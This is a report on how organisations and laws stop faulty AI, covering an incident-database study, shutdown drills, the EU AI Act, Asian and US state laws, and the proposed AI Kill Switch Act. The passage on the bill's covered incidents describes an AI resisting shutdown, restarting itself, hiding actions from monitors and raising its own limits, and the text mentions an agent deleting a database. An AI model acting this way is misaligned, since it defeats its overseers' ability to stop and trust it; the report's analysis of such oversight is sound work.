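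Two less prominent results in the follow-up are more useful because they concern what organisations have done. Among those with AI in production, 23 per cent had never tested whether they could terminate an agent. Among those with AI deployed, 22 per cent, or about 65 organisations (459 × 64% × 22%), had revised, rolled back or restricted at least one deployment in the past year over data security. The second result combines small revisions with full withdrawals, but it suggests that organisations act on their doubts fairly often.

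### What happened in 1,213 incidents

Perez studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, using the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near harms involving AI. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. Where their classifications differed, Perez either decided the case personally or applied rules fixed in advance. Removing 187 of the 1,400 incidents because AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213.

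In 972 of these, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 divide as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private organisation's decision | 76 | 32% |
| An order from an agency or the executive | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud company | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

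The device people usually picture as a kill switch is in the bottom row and was the rarest way of stopping a system. Most stops came from institutions. For example, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after its flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes, and a Brazilian court ordered a halt to facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022.

It is sometimes unclear what Perez counts as a stop. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child in a Californian shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez codes this as no stop because the harm was already over. Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, does count as a stop. The two decisions look much the same to a deployer. If decisions like the mall's counted as stops, the share of incidents with no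 stop would be lower than 80 per cent.

### Missing authority and missing technology

The models also classified each incident by whether a stop would have been feasible, and rated none as impossible to stop even in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents with no stop, somebody had a means of stopping the system and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing, which Perez identifies as legal or institutional authority in 506 incidents and technology in 126.

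| Incidents in which a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| All | 506 | 126 |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Systems that only return an output | 467 | 71 |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 |

Perez uses COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, as an example of missing authority. It influenced bail and sentencing decisions in the United States for years after researchers documented its inaccuracy and racial bias. Turning it off would have been technically simple, but no institution had the job of reviewing and suspending it.

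This kind of authority is mostly a power to make someone else stop. The insurer can stop using its own summary tool without a court's permission, so the 506 incidents don't show that most deployers lack the right to halt AI they license. The incidents are more relevant to a claimant who wants the insurer to stop using the tool, or to an insurer that wants the provider to withdraw the model.

For agentic systems the pattern reverses, with technology missing in 30 incidents and authority in only 5. This is weak evidence that the insurer lacks the technology to stop its payout agent, because only 6 of the 30 incidents involved software agents, while 15 involved vehicles and 8 involved robots. A car that can't recognise a hazard in time needs technology that doesn't exist yet, but the insurer can block a payment with equipment it already owns. Perez also treats this breakdown as exploratory because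 it was not in the preregistered plan.

Agentic systems were stopped in 32 per cent of 120 incidents, compared with 18 per cent of incidents involving systems that only return an output. Perez can't say whether the difference reflects wariness of autonomous machines or the greater danger they pose. Two-thirds of the agentic incidents involved physical harm, so robotaxis may account for more of the result than office software does.

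### How far to trust the incident study

The database contains only reported incidents. It would probably include a deepfake of a politician but not a faulty summary tool that the insurer switched off within hours. Successful stops are therefore likely to be underrepresented, and Perez's 80 per cent is not an estimate of how often organisations fail to stop faulty AI.

The figure is fairly reliable within the database. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system, if anything, in 80 per cent of the retained incidents. In the 677 incidents that they coded identically throughout, the share with no stop was 83 per cent. But agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen for their difficulty, and changed the coding of five.

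Whether a stop had been feasible was harder to judge, and the models agreed in only 60 per cent of incidents. If a company could have shut down its own system but nobody could have required it to, a coder could reasonably describe the stop as available but unused, or as possible but lacking authority. The models disagreed in this way in 273 of the 972 incidents with no stop. Where no other rule decided between the two, Perez chose "available but unused", which works against the article's argument that authority is usually what is missing.

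A different convention favours the argument. Perez's rules automatically classify harm from deepfakes and similar content on platforms as a gap in legal authority, because victims mainly lack a right to have the material removed. One could equally call the gap technical, since no filter reliably catches such content before publication. Perez tested part of this by reversing the 78 cases that a tie-breaking rule had settled. If they all become technical, the legal share falls from 80 per cent to 68 per cent.

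That test leaves out the many cases in which the models had applied the convention themselves. Both models cited it in their reasoning for 249 of the 506 incidents. If all 249 became technical, the result would be:

legal share = (506 − 249) ÷ 632 = 41 per cent

This is an extreme assumption, because a model may have cited the convention in a case it would have classified as legal anyway. But it shows that the finding for AI as a whole depends on how one classifies deepfakes. The finding for economic harm, which is closer to the insurer's problem, is also affected, because Perez names economic harm as one of the three categories that most of these cases fall into.

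The study also doesn't separate organisations that license AI from those that build it, so the 76 private decisions include cases where developers withdrew their own products, as Microsoft did with Tay. The coding records whether a stop happened but not how long it took, so slow and fast halts count the same.

### Timing a shutdown

The most direct way to find out how fast an organisation can stop its AI is to plant a harmless fault and time the response. The insurer could arrange with the payout agent's vendor for the agent to approve a series of invented claims, with the money going to an account the insurer owns. Only a few people would know the date. The clock would start at the first wrong approval and stop when the last payment request reached the payment system. The insurer could find the slowest stage by recording when somebody noticed the fault, when a manager gave the order to stop,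 when an administrator carried it out and when it took effect.

Each licensing arrangement needs its own drill, because the fault and the last harmful act differ.

| The insurer's system | Planted fault | What stops the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Summary tool on a direct API | Summaries of invented reports leave out an injury | The last faulty summary reaches a claims file, including any from a batch |
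| Chatbot on a model from a cloud company | A wrong figure in answers to test customers | The last wrong answer, including any from a substitute model |
| Drafting button in the records software | Drafts for invented complaints promise compensation | The vendor's records show the last request to the model |
| Vendor-hosted payout agent | The agent approves invented claims | The last payment request arrives, and the vendor confirms that the queue is empty |
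| Fraud model on the insurer's own servers | The model flags honest test claims | The last false flag |

If the records vendor can't produce the logs, the insurer should enter the halt time as unknown. If it instead entered the time when the button disappeared from the screen, the least transparent product would look like the fastest to stop.

How the insurer reports the results also matters. Suppose it runs ten drills on the payout agent (these figures are invented). Nine take 20 minutes each, and one, on a Sunday night, takes six hours because nobody at the vendor answers the phone.

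median = 20 minutes

mean = (9 × 20 + 360) ÷ 10 = 54 minutes

At 12 actions a minute, the Sunday drill accounts for 4,320 of the 6,480 actions in all ten drills, or two-thirds. An insurer should publish the longest time as well as the median, because the median alone would hide most of the damage. If staff abandon a drill after eight hours, the insurer should record it as "more than eight hours", because leaving it out would improve the average by removing the worst result.

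One organisation can't run enough drills to detect rare failures. If 20 drills all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. With 100 successful drills, the limit falls to about 3 per cent. A trade association or a regulator could pool results from many insurers and compare the five arrangements. It would have to record the vendor for each drill, since 100 drills that all depend on one vendor's night shift provide much less information than 100 with different vendors.

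Drills would probably still make organisations look faster than they are. Organisations that volunteer are likely to be better prepared than most, and a manager who suspects a drill can order a stop without worrying about unpaid claimants. Reports of real incidents would correct for this if they included the times of the first harmful act, its discovery, the order to stop and the last harmful act. Few reports to a public database will include all four times, but an insurer could collect them for its own incidents at almost no cost.

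ISACA could get better evidence, even from a poll, by asking respondents to choose one AI system, state who runs it, and report when their organisation last stopped it and how long it kept acting after the order. People whose organisation had never stopped one could answer "never", which would be more informative than "don't know".

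## Who must stop a risky system under current law

An insurer that finds a fault in its summary tool can decide for itself whether to switch the tool off, but the EU's AI Act removes that choice for certain kinds of AI. The organisation that uses a risky system will have to suspend it, the company that built it will have to correct it, and public authorities can order its withdrawal. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed most of the duties, so the earliest will apply from December 2027.

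The duties cover *high-risk* systems, which come in two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants or scoring credit. Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices and lifts, and AI that is part of such a product can also count as high-risk. For insurers, Annex III names risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. It doesn't mention claims handling, so the payout agent and the summary tool probably fall outside the high-risk category. A hospital's triage tool more clearly falls within it.

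### A triage tool that ranks patients wrongly

Suppose it is 2029 and all the rules apply. A hospital uses a new tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency. A vendor built the tool on another company's language model. That company updates the model, and the tool starts to rank some patients with chest pain too low.

The vendor is the tool's provider, and its duties began before the sale. Under Article 14(4)(e), the vendor must let the hospital's staff interrupt the tool "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. As Perez notes, the Act doesn't define a safe state. A blank screen would be a poor choice, because the nurses would lose track of who was waiting. A sensible vendor would make the button stop the ranking and leave the patients on screen in order of arrival.

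The hospital must appoint people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the tool, and monitor it according to the vendor's instructions. The central duty is in Article 26(5), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. If the hospital has reason to consider that using the tool as instructed may endanger patients, it must suspend its use and, "without undue delay", inform the vendor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI systems. If a patient has already come to serious harm, the hospital must tell the vendor immediately and then the authority. If it can't reach the vendor, it must report the incident in the vendor's place within 15 days, or ten if a patient has died.

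All this depends on the hospital noticing the fault. Perez points out that the vendor writes the monitoring instructions and that the Act gives the hospital no independent way to find risks. In practice, a nurse who wonders why a visibly ill patient is still in the waiting room may notice the fault before any monitoring system detects it.

If the vendor has reason to consider that the tool breaks the Act's rules, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool, and to inform the hospitals that use it. This protects patients at other hospitals, since the first hospital's suspension covers only its own use.

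The vendor can disable the tool, but it needs the model company to restore the earlier model. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the vendor needs to comply with the Act. The amended version covers AI models by name and makes a breach punishable by a fine. Perez objects that the article doesn't cover what the companies owe each other when someone has to stop the system. The vendor could reply that disabling a faulty tool is one of its duties under the Act, so the agreement must also cover help with doing so. Writing this into the agreement would be safer than arguing about it during an emergency.

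A hospital can also become the provider. If its own programmers turned a general chatbot into a triage tool, the hospital would have to build the stop procedure. The chatbot's maker would have to share what it knew about the system's limitations and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system, which it could probably do with one sentence in its terms.

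If the companies do too little, the national authority can step in. Under the procedure on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* page, it first evaluates the tool. If the tool breaks the rules, the authority orders the responsible company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company fails to do so, the authority must itself restrict the tool or have it withdrawn or recalled. With an invented figure of 200 emergency patients a day, the time allowed for correction alone would cover:

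patients ranked in three weeks = 21 × 200 = 4,200

The evaluation comes before those three weeks and has no deadline. The procedure is suited to taking a bad product off the market, but in an emergency the hospital has to act first.

Two other articles widen the authority's powers. Article 82 lets it demand action on a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. Article 83 covers formal requirements, such as the safety mark and technical documents, and persistent failures to meet them can lead to a recall, according to the European Commission's *Article 83* page. A hospital could therefore lose a tool that works well if its vendor neglects the paperwork.

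The responsible authority depends on the product. If the tool is a medical device and medical-device law already has an equivalent procedure, that procedure replaces the AI Act's, according to the European Commission's *Article 74* page. When one company makes both the model and the system, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the EU's AI Office usually supervises the company. A national authority that suspects such a company of a breach can ask the AI Office to act, but may wait up to four months to hear whether it will.

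The Commission can also act directly against the model company, though this would be a drastic response to one bad triage tool. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, it can "request" that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Party | What it must do | What it can do |
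|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Suspend its own use and report the risk | Ignore the ranking, and block the tool's access to hospital systems |
| Vendor | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall a tool that breaks the rules | Disable the tool for every hospital |
| Model company | Give the vendor the help agreed in writing | Restore the earlier model |
| National authority | Evaluate the tool and order corrections | Give orders that the companies carry out |
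| Commission | Decide whether to use its power | Make the model company restrict or withdraw the model |

The legal duties of the hospital and the vendor fairly closely match what each can do. But only the model company can restore the earlier model, and it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the triage tool, so the duties to correct the tool and to suspend its use fall on others. The Act also does not require anyone to confirm that the tool has stopped. Perez describes the Act's procedure as a chain of notifications, which sets the order in which the parties inform each other but not the order in which they act.

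### Duties for later, powers for now

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Stop procedure, corrective action, supplier agreements and suspension of use (Articles 14, 20, 25 and 26) | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
| National authorities' powers (Articles 79 to 83) | 2 August 2026 |
| Commission's power over general-purpose models (Article 93) | 2 August 2026 |

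The European Union postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Hospitals in the EU therefore have no duty under the AI Act today to suspend a faulty triage tool, although they may well have one under medical or employment law.

The start date of the hospital's duty is also unclear. Annex III includes emergency patient triage, but software that ranks patients may also be a medical device under Annex I. The amended timetable has no rule for a tool that falls under both annexes, so a cautious hospital would plan for December 2027.

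Many tools will remain exempt from the high-risk rules for longer. If the vendor sold the first copy before the relevant date, the rules apply to that copy and later copies of the same type only once the design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed significantly. For AI built on another company's model, much will depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change of design. Replacing one company's model with another's probably would, but a routine update like the one that caused the fault in the triage tool might not.

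The authorities already have their powers, but for now they can use them mainly against banned uses of AI and breaches of the transparency rules. They evaluate a system against the Act's requirements, and those for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An authority that learned of a dangerous triage tool now would do better to use medical-device law, if the tool qualifies as a device.

### Seven binding laws out of forty

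Few other AI laws go even this far. Perez examined forty instruments that govern AI, including laws, treaties, technical standards and company policies, and found that seven contain a binding requirement about stopping a system. They are the EU AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, one Vietnamese law and one Californian law. Perez counted a provision if it let an authority order a halt, obliged a company to carry one out, or required systems to be designed so that they can be halted.

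Of the seven instruments, only the EU AI Act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law cover a system in operation. The others provide for suspending a service or someone's right to use it. None of the seven fully sets out how several companies should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must keep, or when the system may restart. No instrument in force covers the servers, processors or power supply that an agent runs on.

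The count makes the law look slightly weaker than it is. Thirteen of the forty are very similar state laws on companion chatbots. Perez's own chart puts them in a single row, and counting them once gives 7 out of 28, or a quarter. Another nine are technical standards and company frameworks, most of which are voluntary.

Perez also left out laws that regulate an older activity in which people now use AI, such as the Texas law that lets the state suspend a company's authorisation to run self-driving vehicles. The survey excludes general privacy law too, though Italy's data protection authority used it in March 2023 to restrict ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about a month. For the insurer's medical reports, an order from a privacy regulator is probably more likely than one under the AI Act.

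### Korea, Vietnam, China and California

| Law | Who stops the AI | What triggers the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Developers, users or providers, at a government agency's request | Imminent harm to life or body |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI | The business, on the science minister's order | An investigation that finds a breach |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers and providers, by themselves or on an agency's order | A serious incident |
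| China, generative AI rules of 2023 | The provider, by itself or on a regulator's order | Illegal content, or a refusal to correct a breach |
| China, human-like AI rules of 2026 | The provider, by itself or on a regulator's order | A major security threat, or a refusal to correct a breach |
| California, AI Transparency Act | The provider revokes a licence and the customer stops using the system | The customer has disabled the system's labels |

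Korea's older law gives the government the most direct emergency power. The head of any central government agency can ask a company to activate an "emergency shutdown", and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. The law covers users as well as developers, so an agency could make this request to a hospital. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so the system in question might not have one. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how to build one. Perez doubts that a power spread across the whole government, with no body in charge of using it, would work in a real emergency.

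Vietnam's law, in force since 1 March 2026, puts the duty on the companies that have technical control. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, while deployers and users only have to record it, report it and help. This avoids asking a hospital to stop a system it doesn't run. The drawback is that the hospital has no duty under this article to suspend its own use, which it could probably do faster than anyone. Systems already running have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. Meanwhile, the government can still suspend a system if it finds a risk of serious harm.

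The Chinese rules mostly concern services for the public and the content they produce. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, and regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections. The 2026 rules for AI that imitates human company, which took effect on 15 July, require a provider that finds a major security threat to limit or stop the service and store the relevant records. No other law in the survey requires as much preservation of evidence when a system stops. These provisions give a business that rents a Chinese model no comparable right to demand a stop.

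California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, covers built-in labels that identify images, video and sound as AI-generated. If a provider discovers that a customer has altered a licensed system so that it can no longer add the label, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The customer must then stop using the system, and the state's attorney general or a local government lawyer can ask a court to enforce this.

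If the insurer adapted an image generator for its advertisements, it would have to know about this rule, because it could lose the system within four days. The rule does not depend on whether the AI is dangerous, and revoking one customer's licence doesn't switch the system off. Other licensees keep it, and a customer with its own copy of the software could carry on using it until a court intervened.

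Other US state laws mostly require companies to report or disclose problems. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, including cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, and New York will do so from January 2027. Neither state lets the office that receives the reports interrupt the model. Twelve states have companion chatbot laws that are in force or awaiting their effective date. These laws require operators to refer suicidal users to crisis services, but none requires the operator to end the conversation.

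### Rules for banks and insurers

Financial firms had rules about dependence on outside suppliers before they had rules about AI. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It covers digital services in general, which would normally include a rented model or a vendor-hosted agent.

Under DORA, the insurer's contracts must let it terminate if, for example, the supplier seriously breaches the law or the contract, or manages its own risks badly. If the service supports an important function, the insurer also needs a tested exit plan, and the supplier must keep the service going during a transition period. These rules are meant to help a firm leave a supplier over months without disrupting its customers. They don't require a way to stop an agent immediately, though a tested exit plan also gives the insurer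 a fallback if it has to stop one quickly.

DORA also lets national supervisors order financial firms, as a last resort, to suspend their use of a critical supplier's service or end their contracts with it if the supplier fails to deal with a serious risk. EU authorities designate the critical suppliers, and the first list, from November 2025, includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The insurer could therefore have to stop using a model it rents through one of these clouds, even if it had no complaint about the model itself.

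Under the AI Act, the financial supervisor generally acts as the market surveillance authority for high-risk AI at regulated financial firms, so the insurer would deal with a regulator it already knows. A financial firm that follows its sector's rules on internal governance also meets the Act's duty to monitor the system. That exception mentions only monitoring, so the firm would presumably still have to suspend a high-risk system it had reason to think was dangerous.

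Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions in November 2025. The draft would have firms keep an inventory of their AI, judge how much each use matters and control it throughout its life, including AI from outside suppliers. The guidelines would not by themselves force a bank to disable an AI system, because the central bank's guidelines are not binding. A bank that departs from them commits no offence, though the central bank may take the departure into account when it assesses how risky the bank is.

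US banks have even less guidance. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of models with a non-binding version that leaves out generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing fast, according to *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* (Duffus and May, 2026). The regulators expect banks to manage what it leaves out through their own risk controls, and have promised only to ask for information on how banks use AI. A US bank using the insurer's payout agent would have to write its own rules for stopping it.

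Duffus and May want each bank to name a person who can take a model offline, and they warn that this person has no real authority if the vendor's contract doesn't grant it. That is true of stopping the system on the vendor's side, but the bank can still block it at its own end. They also cite a survey of 230 US banking professionals, in which about 72 per cent felt least prepared either to report AI failures to regulators or to stop a model. Duffus and May's employer, Wolters Kluwer, sells compliance services to banks and ran the survey, which measured how prepared people felt rather than what their banks could do.

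They recommend the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, as a structure that banks can use now. Its provision MANAGE 2.4 calls for organisations to have working ways to override, disengage or deactivate AI that performs inconsistently with its intended use, and to make clear who is responsible for doing so. The framework is voluntary, so nobody can fine a bank for ignoring it, but it covers more situations than the AI Act's duty to suspend. For example, it covers the insurer's faulty summary tool, which is plainly not performing as intended, even if the tool is not classed as high-risk.

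### Suspending use without an off-switch

A duty to suspend a system that another company controls may seem unfair or even meaningless. Reed and colleagues cite the principle that whoever is responsible for a risk should both know about it and control it. AI supply chains separate knowledge from control. The developer knows its model's weaknesses and the customer knows how the model will be used, but neither knows both. Some faults appear only when several companies' components work together, so nobody could have warned the hospital about them.

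Perez similarly criticises Article 26(5) because a deployer may lack both the information to decide whether to stop a system and the technical means to stop it across other firms' systems. Airlines employ engineers who can inspect aircraft they didn't build and challenge the manufacturer, but few hospitals could do the same with a language model.

The hospital can comply with Article 26(5) without controlling the system, because the article requires it only to suspend "the use of that system", not to stop the system itself. If the nurses go back to assessing patients themselves and nobody acts on the ranking, the hospital has complied, even if the tool keeps running on the vendor's servers. The hospital doesn't need a shutdown button, a password or the vendor's help to do this.

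This reply is convincing for a tool that only gives advice, as long as staff actually stop using the advice. A tired nurse who can still see the ranking may follow it without meaning to, so the hospital should remove the ranking from the screen. If the tool is an agent that can order tests or send patients home, the hospital also has to block the agent's access to its systems, as the insurer would with its payout agent.

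The hospital also needs a fallback. If its nurses no longer practised triage, obeying Article 26(5) would put patients at risk in a different way, and the Act contains no guidance on how to choose between the two risks.

Where a fallback exists, the duty to suspend a risky tool can change what managers decide. An insurer might keep a faulty tool running because stopping costs twice as much, but Article 26(5) has no exception for cost. What counts as a risk is still open to some argument. The AI Act borrows its definition from EU product law, under which a product presents a risk if the danger goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose. A hospital could argue that a tool which misjudges 2 per cent of patients is acceptable if nurses misjudge 3 per cent (both figures are invented), but it would need good evidence for both numbers, which it is unlikely to have when the fault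 appears. Since the duty begins as soon as the hospital has reason to consider that the tool "may" present a risk, it should suspend the tool first and measure the error rates afterwards.

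## Proposed powers to order a shutdown

In June 2026 an order under export-control law led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its customers. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the US government has enormous power over the most advanced AI but no coherent rules for when to use it.

Several bills would replace this improvisation with a specific power to order AI systems shut down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced one of them, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. It would require large AI companies to keep a working off-switch and let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order them to use it. The bill was still in committee in late November, according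 to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### Who would need an off-switch

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) imposes duties on a company only if it meets three tests. The company must operate an AI system developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at U.S. cloud prices, or operate something that incorporates such a system. It must offer the technology to others, for instance through an API. It and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year.

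The insurer's website chatbot runs on a rented model, so the insurer probably meets the first test and arguably the second. It earns far less than $500 million from the chatbot, so it has no duties under the bill. Nikki Bhargava, the Reed Smith lawyer, also thinks the bill is aimed at the developers of the most advanced models and the first companies to build systems on them. She told TechTarget that ordinary deployers couldn't build the required controls, though she thinks the bill may need to state their exemption more clearly.

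The revenue test is harder to apply to embedded features because the bill has no rule for dividing the price of a bundle. Suppose the records vendor sells $2 billion of software a year and every subscription includes the drafting button. The bill covers the vendor if all that revenue counts, but exempts it if its accountants attribute only 5 per cent, or $100 million, to AI.

A developer's newest system could also be exempt from the rules for months if DHS counted each model's revenue separately, because a model released this spring earned nothing last year. DHS could fix this when it updates its definitions of the covered companies and systems, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It could also lower the $500 million threshold, though it would have to consider the burden on small businesses.

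### What would count as an incident

| Covered incident | Minimum harm | What it might look like at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down | None | The payout agent restarts itself after an administrator stops it |
| Conduct that the developer or operator didn't intend causes deaths or economic damage | 10 deaths or $100 million | Wrong payouts on a very large scale |
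| The AI hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system | None | The agent deletes the log of a payment |
| The AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend | None | The agent raises its own payment limit |

The $100 million threshold would exclude most ordinary faults. The omissions in the insurer's medical summaries cost it €12,000 a day in the earlier example. Treating euros as dollars:

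one insurer = 100,000,000 ÷ 12,000 = 8,333 days, or nearly 23 years

100 insurers with the same fault = 83 days

The bill doesn't specify whether DHS may add up losses across customers, which would matter a good deal if a widely used model had a fault. A fast agent could cause enough losses at a single company to reach the threshold. During its unattended 63-hour weekend, the payout agent takes 12 × 60 × 63 = 45,360 actions. If every action were a wrong payment, the losses would reach the threshold at an average of about $2,205 per payment.

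The fourth kind of incident, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario", has no such threshold. It includes an AI that disobeys its operator in a "high-stakes context", which the bill doesn't define. On a literal reading, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database might qualify, although the damage was far less than $100 million. DHS would have a lot of room to decide what counts as an incident, though it would have to keep its order proportionate to the incident.

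None of the four counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. DHS could reply that the exemption does not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment and another company's live servers are not one. But the bill covers only technology that a company offers to others, so the unreleased model might still fall outside it.

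### The four measures

Every covered company would have to be technically able to take four measures.

| Measure | Effect on customers | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stop inference, the running of the model to produce output | Nobody gets an answer | Actions that agents have already requested |
| End users' access | Nobody can send a request | The company's own use of the model |
| Suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use | One customer or one kind of request stops | Everyone else's work |
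| Shut the system down | The whole service ends | Payments and letters already sent |

The third measure is the most likely to single out a deployer. It applies when the company or DHS decides that an account, user or pattern of use poses a risk of an incident or a breach of the law or the company's terms. DHS could therefore have the insurer's account suspended while other insurers keep theirs.

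The bill doesn't define "shut down" or explain how it differs from stopping inference. This matters most for models that customers run themselves. Anthropic told the California court that it could not shut down the Claude models on the Pentagon's networks. If the duty covers copies like these, developers would have to build a remote switch into them, and customers would lose their protection against a sudden withdrawal. If it doesn't, a shutdown order would leave those copies running.

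DHS would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. The insurer wants to return to an earlier version when an update makes its summaries worse, but the bill does not oblige DHS to require that option. DHS would also have to weigh the risk that any of these measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

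### From the order to the audit

A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, and the payout agent could take 259,200 actions in that time. DHS could issue an order without waiting for the report, once it had determined that an incident had occurred and consulted the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. In the EU, a deployer must act earlier, suspending a high-risk system when it has reason to consider that the system may present a risk.

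The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and *telemetry* (the data recorded about its operation) as soon as practicable. With the weights, investigators could run the same model again and try to reproduce the fault. The bill does not require customers to preserve anything, so the insurer would have to save its own prompts, settings and payment logs.

The company would also have to confirm to DHS that it had carried out the order, and DHS would have to check this by audit, telemetry, inspection or another forensic review. This is better than accepting an acknowledgement, which proved unreliable in Liu and colleagues' test of revocations. But an audit of the model company might not find a payment still waiting in an agent vendor's queue.

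Violating the emergency provisions could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company that only just met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so each day it violated the emergency provisions could cost it about two weeks of that revenue.

### Notice, appeal and the right to ask

The insurer would get notice of an order, but perhaps not in time to prepare. The model company must notify each operator and user "to the extent practicable" and explain how the order might affect them. The bill doesn't require any warning before the model stops. If the insurer uses the model through its records vendor, the model company may not know that the insurer exists, and the vendor would have to pass on the news.

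Only the company that receives the order can appeal. It has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. DHS then has five days to decide, and if it doesn't answer, the appeal fails. A company that used the full 48 hours could therefore win its appeal to DHS and still have its model off for a week, which in the earlier example could leave the insurer with 4,900 unread reports. The company can also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

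The bill gives the insurer no right to ask for a stop. It could write to DHS about its faulty summaries, but DHS would have no duty to reply, and the fault would probably not count as an incident. Bhargava stresses that under the bill the government decides when and how to use the switch.

The bill also has no time limit for an order, no conditions for switching the model back on and no compensation for customers. The insurer might never learn the full reason for the shutdown, because non-public information that companies give DHS would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) identifies business continuity as a concern for companies that use these models.

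Deployers might benefit indirectly. If the law required model providers to build a way to suspend one account or one pattern of use, deployers could ask for the same control in their contracts, and providers could no longer reply that it doesn't exist.

### The other bills and California's order

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to fully shut down any model that cost more than $100 million to train. The requirement would have covered modified versions only if the developer controlled them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it targeted the most expensive models without regard to how risky their uses were. The same objection applies to the $100 million test in Lieu's bill.

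Newsom returned to the idea in September 2026 after a series of incidents with rogue AI (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). His executive order gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend emergency shutoff mechanisms (Mills, *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*, 2026). The options include requiring companies to develop such a mechanism and placing independent verifiers inside them (*Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight*, 2026). The order doesn't itself require any company to build one. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will have to decide what to do with the recommendations.

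In September, US Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). The bill would make developers build a shutdown mechanism into their systems (Stanciuc, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked it, citing the risks and the need to understand AI regulation better (Bolt, *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, 2026).

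Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown's CSET cite four recent proposals for kill switches: Lieu's bill, California's order, Senate bill 5417 and a House bill from Thomas Kean, a New Jersey Republican. They note that some would also let officials order the switch's use.

By December, attention had moved to three broader proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

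| Proposal | Power to stop AI | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
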